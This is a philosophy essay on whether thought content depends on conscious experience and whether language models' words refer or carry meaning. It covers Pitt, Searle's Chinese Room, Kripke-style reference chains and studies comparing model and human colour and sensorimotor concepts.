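In *Intentional psychologism*, Pitt (2008) defends a particularly bold version of the view, proposing that the type of experience is itself the content of a thought and that there is no further content for it to express. He had previously held that the experience of thinking something determines which proposition the thought expresses. On his later view, a thought is the thought that Venus is a planet because of what it is like to think it, just as a sensation is a pain because of how it feels.

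One of Pitt's reasons for tying content to conscious experience is that people usually know what they are thinking without inferring it. If the content of Ruth's thought consisted in causal connections between her brain and Venus, it seems she would need to know about those connections before she could know what she was thinking. Joseph Levine suggests instead that Ruth knows this because she automatically forms a further state that represents what she is thinking. Pitt replies that this explanation works only if thinking involves the kind of experience he describes.

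Pitt answers Frege by distinguishing types from tokens. In Pitt's view, the content of a thought is a type of experience, so Ruth and Tomasz can both think that Venus is a planet, although each has a separate experience. Pitt notes that this resembles Husserl's early theory of meanings as kinds of act.

He also denies that his view would turn logic into a description of how people think. Individual hyenas and baboons are hostile to one another, but it would be absurd to infer that the two species, considered as abstract types, are hostile. Similarly, if one thought often causes another, the causal relation holds between particular experiences. The types they belong to can have logical relations that people's thinking does not follow.

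A less familiar objection starts from the fact that belonging to one type can require belonging to another, as every triangle must also be a three-sided figure. If thoughts are types of experience, it may seem that anyone who thinks a thought must also think everything it implies, which people never do. Pitt replies that implication concerns truth. If Ruth thinks something true, whatever follows from it must also be true, but it need not occur to her. A list of propositions can include one without including everything it implies, whereas a list of figures that includes a triangle always includes a three-sided figure. Pitt considers the objection inconclusive, partly because philosophers lack a clear account of what implication is.

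Frege's remaining point was that nobody can compare two people's ideas. Pitt answers that we know about other people's experiences much as we know about their livers. Ruth has never seen Tomasz's liver, but he is human, so she has good reason to think he has one. Human beings have similar bodies, react in similar ways and can tell one another what they are thinking. This is a good answer to doubts that Ruth can know anything about Tomasz's experiences. But Pitt needs their experiences to be of exactly the same type, and similar bodies are weaker evidence for that.

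### Whether people share these experiences

In *Is Psychologism Unavoidable in a Phenomenologically Adequate Account of Mental Content?*, Sacchi (2022) accepts that different people can have the same type of experience, but doubts that they often do. She imagines a botanist and a layperson thinking about the pohutukawa, a tree. If the botanist's expertise changes what it is like to think about the tree, Pitt's theory implies that the two have different concepts. Pitt could reply that only a core of the experience matters, but then he has to say what belongs to the core. Sacchi points out that theories of inferential role face a similar problem. Replacing inferences with experiences therefore does not make it easier to explain how an expert and a beginner can share a thought.

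Sacchi also requires that people be able to show, by what they say and do, which concepts they have. She imagines creatures whose experience of thinking "or" is exactly like ours, but who always use the word to exclude the case where both alternatives are true. If Ruth is tired and hungry, they will deny that she is tired or hungry. Pitt's theory implies that they have our concept, but it is more natural to say that theirs is different. Pitt could reply that such creatures are impossible, since anyone with our experience would use the word as we do. But he would then need to explain why an experience must come with a particular use.

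According to Sacchi, people first learn to use a word, and any special experience of thinking with the concept is a side effect. But this order of learning does not settle what a concept is, because using a word could produce a concept without being what the concept consists of.

Sacchi proposes a different role for experience. She holds that contents are abstract and public, much as Frege believed. When someone consciously thinks that the magnolia in her garden has bloomed, a mental representation occurs in her mind, and its experiential qualities present the content to her. These qualities explain why the content seems to be in her mind and how she knows what she is thinking. Another person's representation could have different qualities but the same content. Sacchi also allows that people can entertain contents unconsciously, through representations that lack such qualities.

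This explains agreement better than Pitt's theory does. But Sacchi still has to say what gives a representation its content, and why the experiential qualities are a reliable guide to that content if they do not determine it.

Crane uses the name "psychologism" for a different view, which he defends: that aboutness involves more than the conditions under which a thought would be true. Frege counted wishes and imaginings among the ideas that belong to one mind, and Crane points out that these are about things, as a wish for a fat pig is about a pig. Two experiences can also present the same scene differently but be accurate under the same conditions. For example, a pig can look blurred without the experience representing the pig itself as having fuzzy edges.

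If Crane is right, private mental states are more than raw feelings, and a theory that covers only true-or-false contents leaves out part of what the mind does. But this does not show that true-or-false contents consist of experiences. Crane thinks Frege could consistently hold that some mental acts have public contents while others have contents that are neither true nor false.

### The Chinese Room

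Like Strawson, John Searle used the difference between knowing a language and not knowing it. In "Minds, Brains, and Programs" (1980), he imagined himself, knowing no Chinese, locked in a room with boxes of Chinese characters and a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese, and he follows the rulebook to choose which characters to pass back, going only by the characters' shapes. The rules are so good that his answers look like a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand any of the answers. Since he is doing what a computer does when it runs a program, Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

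According to the "systems reply", the man is only one part of a larger system, like the processor in a computer, and the whole system understands Chinese even though he does not. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still would not understand Chinese.

This answer assumes that if the man does not understand, nothing produced by his activity does. Defenders of the systems reply can deny this. Suppose the Chinese answers express a love of opera, but the man hates opera. The opinion is not his, so if it is anyone's, it belongs to another thinker that his activity sustains. That is hard to believe, but our intuitions about someone who has memorised a rulebook large enough to answer any question are also hard to trust. The Chinese Room shows that someone can produce the right sentences without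 understanding them, but it does not prove that no program could give rise to understanding.

The example also does not establish why the man fails to understand Chinese. He is conscious that English questions mean something to him and Chinese ones do not. But someone who thinks content comes from contact with the world could explain his failure by pointing out that nothing in the room connects the characters with the things they stand for.

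Searle distinguished the aboutness of minds from that of words, and *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) applies this distinction to language models. It defines intrinsic (or original) intentionality as aboutness that does not depend on outside interpretation, and derived intentionality as aboutness that users or other interpreters attribute. If Ruth ties a knot in her handkerchief to remind herself to phone her sister, the knot is about the phone call only because she gave it that use. Her intention to phone is about the call even if nobody interprets it.

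A state might have original content without being conscious, for example through a causal connection with Venus, so Searle gave a separate argument in the early 1990s for linking original content to consciousness. Every intentional state presents its object in some way, which he called the state's "aspectual shape". Ava's beliefs, for example, present Venus as the Morning Star or as the Evening Star. Searle argued that unconscious facts about the brain or behaviour cannot determine aspectual shape. He concluded that an unconscious state has content only if it is a disposition to have a conscious state.

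Robert Van Gulick objected that Searle's notion of aspectual shape already assumes consciousness. If the notion requires only that Ava represents Venus in two ways, consciousness is less clearly necessary. One unconscious state might lead her to look for the Morning Star at dawn while another leads her to look for the Evening Star at dusk.

### Beliefs that nobody is thinking about

Ruth still believes that Venus is a planet during dreamless sleep. Searle can say that she is disposed to think this consciously. Strawson agrees about the disposition but denies that it is a state with content. For ordinary beliefs, this disagreement may be mostly about words.

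A harder case is a manager who sincerely thinks, whenever he considers the question, that women are as capable as men, but who repeatedly gives the more demanding work to less qualified men. We would naturally say he unconsciously believes something he would consciously reject. His behaviour is our evidence for the content of that belief, and there may be no matching conscious thought for him to have.

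Cognitive scientists also say that the brain represents the grammar of a sentence through processes the listener is never aware of. Searle denies that such states have content. Pitt and David Bourget suggest that some unconscious states may be experiences that the person does not notice, but this makes the theory hard to test. Kriegel holds that a state without experience has a particular content if an ideally rational interpreter who knew all the other relevant facts would be disposed to ascribe that content to it. This account covers both the manager's belief and the brain's processing of grammar, but it makes their content depend on the interpreter's experience rather than the thinker's.

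### The same experiences in different places

Putnam's Twin Earth case challenges the view that experience settles the whole content of a thought, because Oscar and his twin could have the same experiences while thinking about different liquids. Siewert and Katalin Farkas hold that such thinkers share a content, which is true or false only relative to a thinker's surroundings. This content is narrow, so it cannot by itself be what two people disagree about. Horgan and Tienson instead allow each thought two contents, one determined by experience and another that also depends on the environment. On their view, experience still has an important role, but it does not by itself determine which liquid Oscar is thinking about.

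Defenders of phenomenal intentionality imagine a brain in a vat that receives the same stimulation as the brain of a woman lying on a beach. It seems that the brain in the vat would also believe, falsely, that it was lying on a beach. Wilson doubts that this intuition is independent of the theory it supports. Even if the intuition is sound, it shows at most that experience is sufficient for some contents. The claim that all thought requires experience needs a further argument.

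### Thinking without images or inner speech

Lennon notes in *What can aphantasia tell us about conscious thought?* that most people, when asked how many windows are in their kitchen, probably answer by picturing the room, but that some can answer without a visual image. The inability to form such images is called aphantasia. If thoughts consisted of mental pictures, it would be hard to explain how these people think about their kitchens.

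Pitt can welcome this result, because he does not identify the experience of thinking with imagery. Someone who consciously thinks about windows without picturing any may still have some other experience of thinking about them. But people without visual images may still hear words in their heads, so people who report neither images nor inner speech would be a better test. Pitt's view gains support if they still notice a difference between thinking about windows and thinking about doors, and loses support if they notice none but reason well about both. Such reports would not be decisive, since people can overlook or misdescribe their own experiences.

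### If thinking requires experience

If mental content requires conscious experience, a machine without experiences has no thoughts, however good its answers are. Masi (2026), in *No Consciousness?*, argues that meaning requires consciousness and applies this to language models. The machine's sentences could still have derived content, as the answers passed out of the Chinese Room do.

In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it, and argue that understanding need not involve experience. Even some versions of phenomenal intentionality may allow an unconscious machine to have thoughts. On Kriegel's account, for example, the machine's states could have derived content if an ideal interpreter would ascribe content to them. The argument against machine thought therefore needs the stronger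 claim that thought requires the thinker's *own* experience.

Consciousness might also not be enough for content. Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a conscious language model would not necessarily mean anything by its words. He illustrates this with a thought experiment about copying hieroglyphs. A person can consciously copy signs without knowing what they mean. Pitt could reply that the copyist lacks the particular experience of thinking what the hieroglyphs express. In that case, having some experience would not be enough for a language model either, since a model that felt only warmth would not thereby think that Venus is a planet.

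No one has settled whether any AI system is conscious. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) states that language models are not. Schwitzgebel (2025), in *AI & Consciousness*, argues that experts do not know, and that consciousness in near-term AI might be impossible but is not obviously so. Tests of what models can report about themselves have not settled this either. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that its results might be evidence of "access consciousness", meaning that information is available for reasoning and report, but says the results do not directly address whether the models have subjective experience.

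Pitt's way of learning about other minds is little help with language models. Ruth can draw conclusions about Tomasz's experiences because he is built much as she is, and she can usually trust his sincere reports. A language model is built very differently, and it learned to produce such reports from people's written descriptions of their own experiences, so it could produce similar sentences whether or not it had any experiences.

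## Whether the words of a language model have public meaning

A language model might write "Venus is a planet" without experiencing anything, and its sentence might still mean that Venus is a planet. In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described a case that makes people doubt that the sentence would have this meaning. An ant crawling across sand happens to leave a line that looks like a caricature of Winston Churchill. The ant has never seen Churchill, and Putnam held that its track does not depict him, although a passer-by could use it as a picture.

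Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, give an example that uses sentences instead of pictures. At a picnic, some ants form a pattern that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke is wrong, because Kurt Gödel proved it, but he has still said something about Peano, whereas the ants have said nothing. This would be true even if nobody read the message or saw the pattern. The question is whether a model's output is more like the message or the pattern.

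A word can refer to something other than what its speaker has in mind. In Kripke's example, two people see Smith raking leaves in the distance, mistake him for Jones, and say that Jones is raking the leaves. The name "Jones" still refers to Jones, even though the speakers have Smith in mind. Mandelkern and Linzen ask only what a model's words refer to, so they don't need to settle whether the model has anything in mind.

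### The octopus on the cable

In 2020 the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument against meaning in language models. They imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns which words tend to follow which, and starts to answer in place of one of them. When the other islander asks how to fight off a bear with some sticks, the octopus has no useful reply, because it cannot connect the words with sticks or bears. Bender and Koller concluded that a system trained only on form (marks and their arrangement) cannot learn meaning.

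The octopus story combines a prediction about performance with a claim about meaning. The prediction now looks wrong, since language models give sensible advice on many unfamiliar practical problems. But the claim about meaning does not depend on the prediction. According to *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?* (Koch 2025), Bender and Koller held that even an octopus that used "coconut" perfectly would not know what the word meant.

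Even if they were right, a word that a system produces may have a meaning that the system has failed to learn. A pupil who copies a Latin motto onto a poster may have no idea what it means, but the motto still has its usual meaning. The octopus test also sets too high a standard for speakers, because people who cannot tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms by relying on others who can.

Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) replied that reference is only part of meaning. On their view, meaning arises from conceptual role, which consists of the relations among a system's internal states, and language models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Text provides plenty of evidence about what "scarlet" implies and excludes. This is a good answer to the claim that a system can learn nothing about meaning from form. However, as the Twin Earth case showed, the inferences that connect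 words do not by themselves determine what the words are about. Mandelkern and Linzen allow that drawing suitable inferences might still be necessary for reference, and they see no special difficulty for models in doing so.

### Pictures and tools

Many current systems are not in the octopus's position, because developers also train them on pictures and connect them to software tools. Martin Schüle suggests in *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* that such systems could ground their words in images or sensor data. A system that labels a photograph of the evening sky "Venus" makes something like Sellars's entry move. If it then turns a telescope towards the planet, it makes something like an exit move. These connections rule out many interpretations of its words.

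But a photograph of a lake would look the same on Twin Earth, and no photograph shows Aristotle or the square root of 2. Schüle adds that the system's access to the world would still be indirect, and that sentences matter more than single words because only sentences can be true. Someone can match "Venus" and "moon" with the right objects and still write that Venus has a moon. Tools can help check such a sentence, but a model that looks up Aristotle's birthplace finds more text, and it still has access to much of what it writes about only through other people's words.

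### Chains of communication in the training text

People, too, learn most names through other people's words. Suppose Luke has read only one sentence about Peano, the false one he repeated. His only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel, yet his message is about Peano. Kripke explains this by the history of the name. Someone gave Peano his name, others picked it up, and a chain of uses leads from them to the sentence Luke read. The ants' pattern is not part of any such chain.

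Mandelkern and Linzen point out that the names in a model's training text have histories of this kind, whether or not the model has access to them, so that text too is more than bare form. They think the model's ordinary-looking use of language counts in favour of its having joined the community whose words it learns, though they do not claim to have proved this.

To join a chain, Kripke held, people who learn a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark lacks that intention, and so is not using it to talk about the emperor. Koch, who assumes that models have no intentions, argues that the purpose of this requirement is to keep later uses of a name continuous with earlier ones. Once people have learned "Obama", they do not need a fresh intention each time they say it, as long as they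 do not decide to use it differently. A model cannot make that decision, and developers build it to use words as they are used in its training text, so its design provides the continuity that an intention provides for people.

Koch's condition is that uses of the name in the training text lead back to a bearer, and that the model's design makes its uses of the name a continuation of those in the text. Green (2025), in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, calls Koch's strategy needlessly controversial. One of his objections is that people do not appear to learn words by building vectors from statistics. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that different mechanisms can continue the same practice. The reply is fair, since devices as different as a sundial and a quartz watch can both tell the time.

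In *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, Wheeler (2025) raises a more serious objection, that training does not treat people's posts as sentences at all. The posts only supply data about which words follow which. If someone counts how often "and" occurs in philosophy books, it does not matter to the count that Kant was expressing propositions. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's account of its own workings, which is weak evidence, but his description of the training task is broadly right.

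The comparison with counting is less convincing. Unlike counting, training produces a system that writes "Venus" in many of the places where people would. It does so because people have used that word for the planet. If astronomers had called it "Juno", the model would write "Juno". This dependence gives Koch the continuity he needs, even if training does not treat the posts as claims.

Wheeler's objection still raises a difficulty, because many people are called Tom Jones and training mixes together the uses of all their names. A person who says "Tom Jones" can intend to continue a particular chain. When a model uses the name, the surrounding words often determine the chain, as in a sentence about the singer's concerts in Las Vegas. But if a model prints only "Tom Jones was tired", perhaps nothing settles which man the name refers to. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model's words may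 be indeterminate in this way, and think that people's words sometimes are too.

### What the designers wanted

Wheeler argues that a language model's output can have meaning because its designers intended it to produce true and relevant sentences, and succeeded. He imagines sharing an e-mail account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and receiving offers for "SAMUEL" from a bank's computer. Nobody at the bank has either man in mind, but each message refers to one of them because the bank and its customers take part in a system with that purpose. Similarly, a thermostat that displays the right temperature displays a truth because its makers designed it to do so. On this view, if an exact duplicate of a model came into existence by accident, without any training on human text, its output would not be true or false.

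On this account, an output has a truth-value if it comes from a system that people designed to state truths and that generally works as they intended. This makes meaning depend too much on the designers' aims. Suppose a laboratory trained the same model on the same text, but only to compress files. If the model printed "Venus is a planet", the sentence would still seem to be about Venus. Koch's account can explain this, because the laboratory's aims do not change the history of the word "Venus".

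Wheeler also thinks that a model treats names roughly as descriptions. But then a model that had learned about Peano only from the sentence Luke read would use "Peano" to refer to Gödel. Kripke's examples give us good reason to reject this result for people, and Wheeler does not show why we should accept it for models.

### Naming practices and the functions of words

Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, argues that philosophers have often applied the wrong kind of theory to a model's output, namely theories of mental content, which explain what makes a mental state about something. In 2023 Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière applied one such theory, which sets two conditions for a state to be about something. The state must have a causal link with that thing, and the system must have a function directed at the world, as a frog's visual system has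 the function of helping it catch flies.

The causal link can run through text, as our link with Aristotle does. But Grindrod doubts that predicting the next word gives a model a function directed at the world. A model could become very good at predicting texts in an artificial language that nobody had ever given a meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that later training on people's ratings might supply the missing function. Grindrod finds it odd that such a marginal stage of training could make the difference. That reply is weaker now that developers also train models extensively by rewarding correct answers in mathematics and programming.

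Even if models fail these conditions, Grindrod does not infer that their outputs are meaningless. He wants to know whether to group models with ordinary speakers or with parrots, and theories of *linguistic* content describe what ordinary speakers do. Speakers rely on a language that already has meanings, whereas some mental states, such as perceptions, do not rely on an existing system of meanings. People's intentions may have been necessary to establish a language's conventions, but it does not follow that each use of the language requires an intention. For example, somebody had to decide that a red light means "stop", but a traffic light can show that signal without intending anything.

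Grindrod applies two theories of this kind. Gareth Evans held that each name has a *naming practice*, a body of information that a community associates with the name's bearer. "Producers" can add to this information because they deal with the bearer directly. "Consumers", such as everyone who uses the name "Aristotle" today, rely on what the practice already contains.

Grindrod requires the model to have stored the information that belongs to the practice. One piece of evidence that models meet this condition is that they can sort the names in "Barbara came to the UK to work in the NHS" into a person, a place and an organisation. He concludes that models can use names as consumers but never as producers. Evans also required speakers to show an intention to take part in a particular practice. Grindrod drops this requirement, so he needs another way to deal with ambiguous names. He suggests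 that later conversation might settle which bearer a name had.

Ruth Millikan's theory starts from the fact that people keep reproducing a word because it does something useful for both speakers and hearers. This is the word's function, and a particular token has the word's meaning if the function helps explain why the token occurs. The function of "Churchill" would not help explain why an ant traced the shape of the word. Grindrod thinks a word's function also does not help explain the output of a very simple program that chooses each word based only on the previous one. But a language model has analysed a word's uses so thoroughly that the word's function affects when the model produces it.

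This contrast is a matter of degree. The simple program may write "Venus" after "planet" because people have often put the two words together for a purpose. So either some of the simple program's words count as meaningful under Millikan's condition, or the condition needs a threshold that Grindrod does not provide. Still, a language model is much less like the ant than the simple program is.

### A name the model has made up

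The four accounts agree about a familiar name such as "Venus", but not about an invented one. Suppose Ruth asks a model about early comet hunters and it prints "Odile Marchbank discovered a comet in 1911", although the name appears in neither its training text nor Ruth's question.

On Koch's account, the name refers to nobody, because no chain leads from it to a bearer. This would be true even if a woman called Odile Marchbank lived in Leeds. Koch makes a similar point with "Buguhajorishka", a name he made up at random. If somebody has that name but no causal connection with him, he has not referred to that person. Evans's theory gives the same result, since the model had no established practice to take the name from. If readers repeated the story, a practice might develop, but the name would still have no bearer.

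Wheeler's account suggests a different result. When a faulty thermostat displays 90 degrees in a cold room, the reading is false, not meaningless. If the model treats the name as a description, its sentence means roughly that a woman called Odile Marchbank discovered a comet in 1911. That is true if, by luck, there was such a woman, and false otherwise. Koch's result is more plausible, because a lucky match does not make the sentence about that woman. A novelist who invents a detective has not written about a real detective who happens to have the same name and career.

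Millikan's theory explains why the sentence is not nonsense. The invented name has no history of use, but "discovered", "comet" and the declarative form do, and the function of the declarative form is to give hearers beliefs. Ruth can understand the sentence well enough to look for Odile Marchbank in a catalogue. Frege might treat the sentence like one about Odysseus, which he said expresses a thought but is neither true nor false if Odysseus never existed. If we treated the name as a description, the sentence would be false on Russell's analysis of "The present King of France is bald". On either view, the other words in the sentence still have their meanings.

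A model can also introduce a name by description, for example by proposing "Marchbank" as a name for the largest crater on Venus. Koch thinks that if users picked up such a name, it would plausibly become a new name in our language. But he argued that a model can refer without intentions because its design continues an existing practice, and a new name has no existing practice behind it. The users, rather than the model, may give the name its reference when they adopt the proposal.

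### Whether word vectors are senses

These routes concern reference, but Frege also thought that words have senses. Schüle lists eight features of Fregean sense and finds most of them in the vectors a model uses to represent words. A vector is neither a mark on the page nor a thing in the world. "Odysseus" can have a vector even if Odysseus never existed, and the vectors of a sentence's words help to determine how the model represents the sentence. Schüle claims only that vectors resemble Fregean senses.

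Frege required that many people be able to share a sense. Schüle argues that vectors are not private, because anyone with access to a model can inspect them, and that similar training on similar data produces similar representations. But an engineer who knows no English can read every number in the vector for "Venus" without learning what the word means, so inspecting a vector is not the same as grasping a sense.

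The particular numbers in a model's vectors do not matter either. Suppose the vector for "Venus" begins with 3 and 1, and the vector for "Mars" with 2 and 5. If engineers swap the first two numbers in every vector and rearrange the model's weights to match, the model will give the same probabilities as before. Anything two models share must therefore lie in how their vectors are related, not in the vectors themselves. If Ruth shares a sense with a model, that sense must be even more abstract, since she can understand "Venus" without having the model's list of numbers.

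Vectors also do not divide up uses of words as senses do. Older programs gave "bank" the same vector for the side of a river and a place to keep money, which is too coarse. A transformer divides uses too finely, because its vector for "Venus" changes with the surrounding words. We can infer from "Venus is a planet" and "Venus is bright" that some planet is bright, but only if "Venus" has the same sense in both. We could group vectors that are close together, but we would already need to know which uses have the same sense to decide how close the vectors must be.

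Schüle grants that models trained only on text lack direct reference. He suggests they seem to treat words as Frege thought we use them in indirect speech, where a word refers to its usual sense. This cannot be right about the sentences they print, because "Venus" would then refer to its sense, which is not a planet, and "Venus is a planet" would be false whenever a model printed it.

Frege also held that sense determines reference. A sense may have no reference, but two words with the same sense cannot refer to different things. Suppose people on Earth and Twin Earth had written exactly the same books by 1750, and engineers later trained a model on each planet's books, with the same initial settings and procedure. The two models would have identical vectors for "water". But on Kripke's account, the word would refer to H₂O in one model's output and to XYZ in the other's, because its uses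 in the two sets of books have different histories. Frege could reply that the words have different senses, but then their senses could not be their vectors. If both models printed "Rivers carry water to the sea", the two sentences would differ in meaning, and someone could discover the difference only by finding out which planet's language each model had learned.

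## What language models recover of human conceptual structure

Two models with identical vectors for "water" might refer to different liquids. Researchers can still measure how closely a model's arrangement of concepts matches people's, for example by testing whether it treats orange as closer to red than to blue. Colour is a demanding test because private sensation seems to matter more to what "scarlet" means than to what "seven" means.

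### Matching 93 colours without labels

The usual method is to ask people and models to rate how alike pairs of colours are, and then correlate their ratings. The correlation can be high even if a model distinguishes reds from greens but confuses the shades within each group. The method also assumes that a person's red corresponds to the model's red.

Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2023) dropped that assumption in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*. They used ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision and 257 with red-green colour blindness, who had judged pairs drawn from 93 colours on a scale from 0 (very similar) to 7 (very different). GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, OpenAI models that are now several generations old, rated the same pairs. The models received each colour only as the code that tells a screen how much red, green and blue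 to show.

A program then compared two tables of ratings without knowing which colour was which. In simplified form, it looked for the matching *m* that minimises

mismatch = sum over all pairs *i*, *j* of [*D*(*i*, *j*) − *D*′(*m*(*i*), *m*(*j*))]²

Here *D* is how dissimilar two colours are according to people, and *D*′ is how dissimilar the matched colours are in the model. Suppose people place red and orange 2 apart, red and blue 6, and orange and blue 7. In the model, the unlabelled colours A and B are 2.5 apart, A and C 6.5, and B and C 7. If A is red, B orange and C blue, the mismatch is 0.25 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.5. Swapping A and B raises it to 0.25 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.5, so the first matching is better.

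The researchers used the labels only at the end, to count how many colours the program had matched correctly. This table compares the models, and two standard formulas for the distance between colours, with people who have typical colour vision:

| | Correlation of ratings | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| LAB formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
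| RGB formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Guessing would match about 1.1% of the colours correctly. The LAB formula correlates with human ratings nearly as well as GPT-4 does, but the program matched only four colours correctly using the formula, compared with 85 using GPT-4. So a correlation of 0.7 is possible even when the program matches almost every colour incorrectly.

GPT-4 must have drawn on something it learned rather than just working out distances from the numbers in the colour codes, because the RGB formula does exactly that and fails. GPT-4's ratings also fitted those of people with typical vision far better than colour-blind people's ratings did, which gave only 7.5% correct matches. A version of GPT-4 that received colour patches instead of codes did slightly worse.

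The experiment measured only GPT-4's answers, and Kawakita and colleagues leave open how it represents colours internally. They also mentioned in the instructions that people had described the colours, so GPT-4 may have been predicting human ratings. The participants came from an English-speaking region and the models had probably learned mostly from English text, which may have increased the agreement between them.

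### Could two people's colours be swapped?

Perhaps ripe tomatoes look to Tomasz the way grass looks to Ruth, and grass looks to him the way tomatoes look to her, although both call tomatoes "red". Correlating their ratings would not test this properly. *Is my "red" your "red"?*, a study of human colour judgements, points out that this conventional comparison assumes the same stimulus produces matching experiences in different people. A comparison without labels could in principle match Ruth's red with Tomasz's green.

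Such a comparison is informative only if the structure has few symmetries. If people found red and green equally different from yellow, and likewise from every other colour, exchanging red and green would not change any rating, and the program could not determine which matching was correct. Its success with 85 colours suggests that the real structure is asymmetric enough to fit in only one way. Frege's two geometers could exchange points and planes without noticing, but a swap of two colours should be detectable. If Tomasz's red and green were exchanged and pumpkins looked the same to him as to Ruth, he would say that pumpkins look more like grass than like tomatoes.

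In *Recent claims we all see the same colors are mistaken*, the philosopher Keith Allen describes a possibility that this test does not rule out. If someone sees red differently from another person, they might see every other colour differently too, so that all the relations between colours stay the same. Tomasz's experiences might be unlike any that Ruth has ever had and still resemble one another as hers do. Allen adds that a model can produce a matching structure, but that this does not show the model has conscious experiences of colour. If GPT-4 has none, its results show that ratings can match human ones without any experience of colour.

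The human results also come from comparing group averages. The researchers say in a University of Tokyo press release that they still need to align one individual with another, so they have not yet shown that Ruth's structure fits Tomasz's.

For thoughts about colour, the more important limit concerns reference. Suppose a perfumer made 93 scents that resembled one another exactly as the colours do. The program would pair each colour with one scent, but nobody would conclude that "scarlet" refers to a smell. A unique match rules out rearranging the items within a structure, but it does not determine what those items are, as Newman's objection would lead us to expect. In the experiment, the codes had already tied each rating to a colour on a screen. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein 2024) accordingly treats a structural match as only one of five conditions that theories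 place on mental representation, and cites work on colour as evidence that models meet that condition.

### Colour inside the models

Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2026), in *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models*, examined models' internal vectors instead of their answers. They gave six openly available models descriptions of colours that people had written in several languages, some plain ("dark green") and others fanciful ("garden's darkest night"). At each layer they averaged the vectors for the words in a description and tested whether descriptions of similar colours had similar vectors. Their score is 1 if the pattern of similarities between the vectors matches the pattern between the colours in the LAB colour space, and close to 0 if the two patterns are unrelated.

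On the two large collections of descriptions, the scores never rose much above 0.2. They peaked in the early layers and then fell by about 80% before the last layer, where the model predicts the next word. Peak scores were three to four times as high for descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", as for those without one, such as "dull teal".

This modest alignment may reflect little knowledge of how colours look. In a control with smaller samples, three of the five models tested scored highest at layer zero, before they had combined the words. The representations of "dark green" and "light green" at that layer may be similar simply because both phrases contain "green".

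The models nevertheless contain more information about colour than the scores indicate. A simple classifier trained on the vectors from one early layer of Mistral-7B could tell warm colours from cool ones with 96.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. A classifier can therefore recover information about colour that the overall arrangement of the vectors does not reflect.

These results do not conflict with the GPT-4 experiment. The six models are small and were not asked to compare colours. A system can give good answers about similarity when asked, even if its vectors are not organised by similarity. Loyola and colleagues propose that the vectors mainly reflect how people talk about colours, which is what training to predict text would reward.

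### What text conveys about a flower

*Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to about 4,442 words. Volunteers had already rated these words on 18 scales. Seven scales measure properties not directly tied to the senses or the body, such as how exciting the word "flower" is. Six measure how much people experience a flower through a given sense, such as smell, and five measure how much they experience it by moving a part of the body, such as the hands or torso. The study collected answers to the same questions from GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini.

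For each model and scale, the researchers tested whether the model agreed with individual people less than people agreed with one another. They found no credible evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 cases on the non-bodily scales, 4 of 24 on the sensory scales and 2 of 20 on the motor scales. All six sensory and motor cases without such evidence involved GPT-4.

Looking at each scale separately can hide how concepts are related. Pasta and roses both smell strongly, but pasta is more like noodles than like roses because of how it looks and tastes. Xu and colleagues therefore also combined the scales and compared the distances between words. The models again did best on the non-bodily scales. The two OpenAI models did almost as well on the sensory scales but much worse on the motor scales, while the Google models did much worse on both.

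Language models may be weak on movement because people need to move to acquire this part of a concept, or because people write about it too rarely. Few writers mention that picking a flower uses the hand, because every reader knows it. On the second explanation, text could convey the missing features if enough people wrote them down, so the gap does not show that language cannot convey them.

It is also unclear how many of these features belong to the content of a thought. Frege's horseman and zoologist connect different ideas with the name "Bucephalus" but can think the same thing about the horse. Similarly, a model might misjudge how strongly people associate flowers with their hands and still use "flower" correctly in every inference. This objection is weaker for a word like "chew", since someone who does not know that people chew with their mouths has missed part of its meaning.

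Xu and colleagues suggest that training on pictures helps. GPT-4 and Gemini, which had learned from images as well as text, improved on their text-only predecessors most on the scales that people associate with vision. The strength of a scale's link with vision accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement and 26% in Gemini's. But the newer models also differed from the older ones in other ways. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) also reports a contrary result. GPT-4's visual ratings correlated with people's at 0.690, almost matching the agreement among people (0.696), whereas GPT-4o, a later model built to handle several kinds of input, reached only 0.439.

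Qiu (2025) is more optimistic about text, concluding that structured, human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language alone. Most of the non-bodily results support this, but the sensory and motor results suggest that the structure is weaker in those domains, at least in the models tested.

### What newer models list when nobody prompts them

These gaps might have closed in newer models. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) tested 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, with three experiments that psychologists designed for people.

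In one experiment, the models rated how closely each of 751 nouns related to 14 features, such as colour, emotion and morality. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at about 0.76, while those of two groups of people would correlate at about 0.89. Larger models' ratings were closer to people's.

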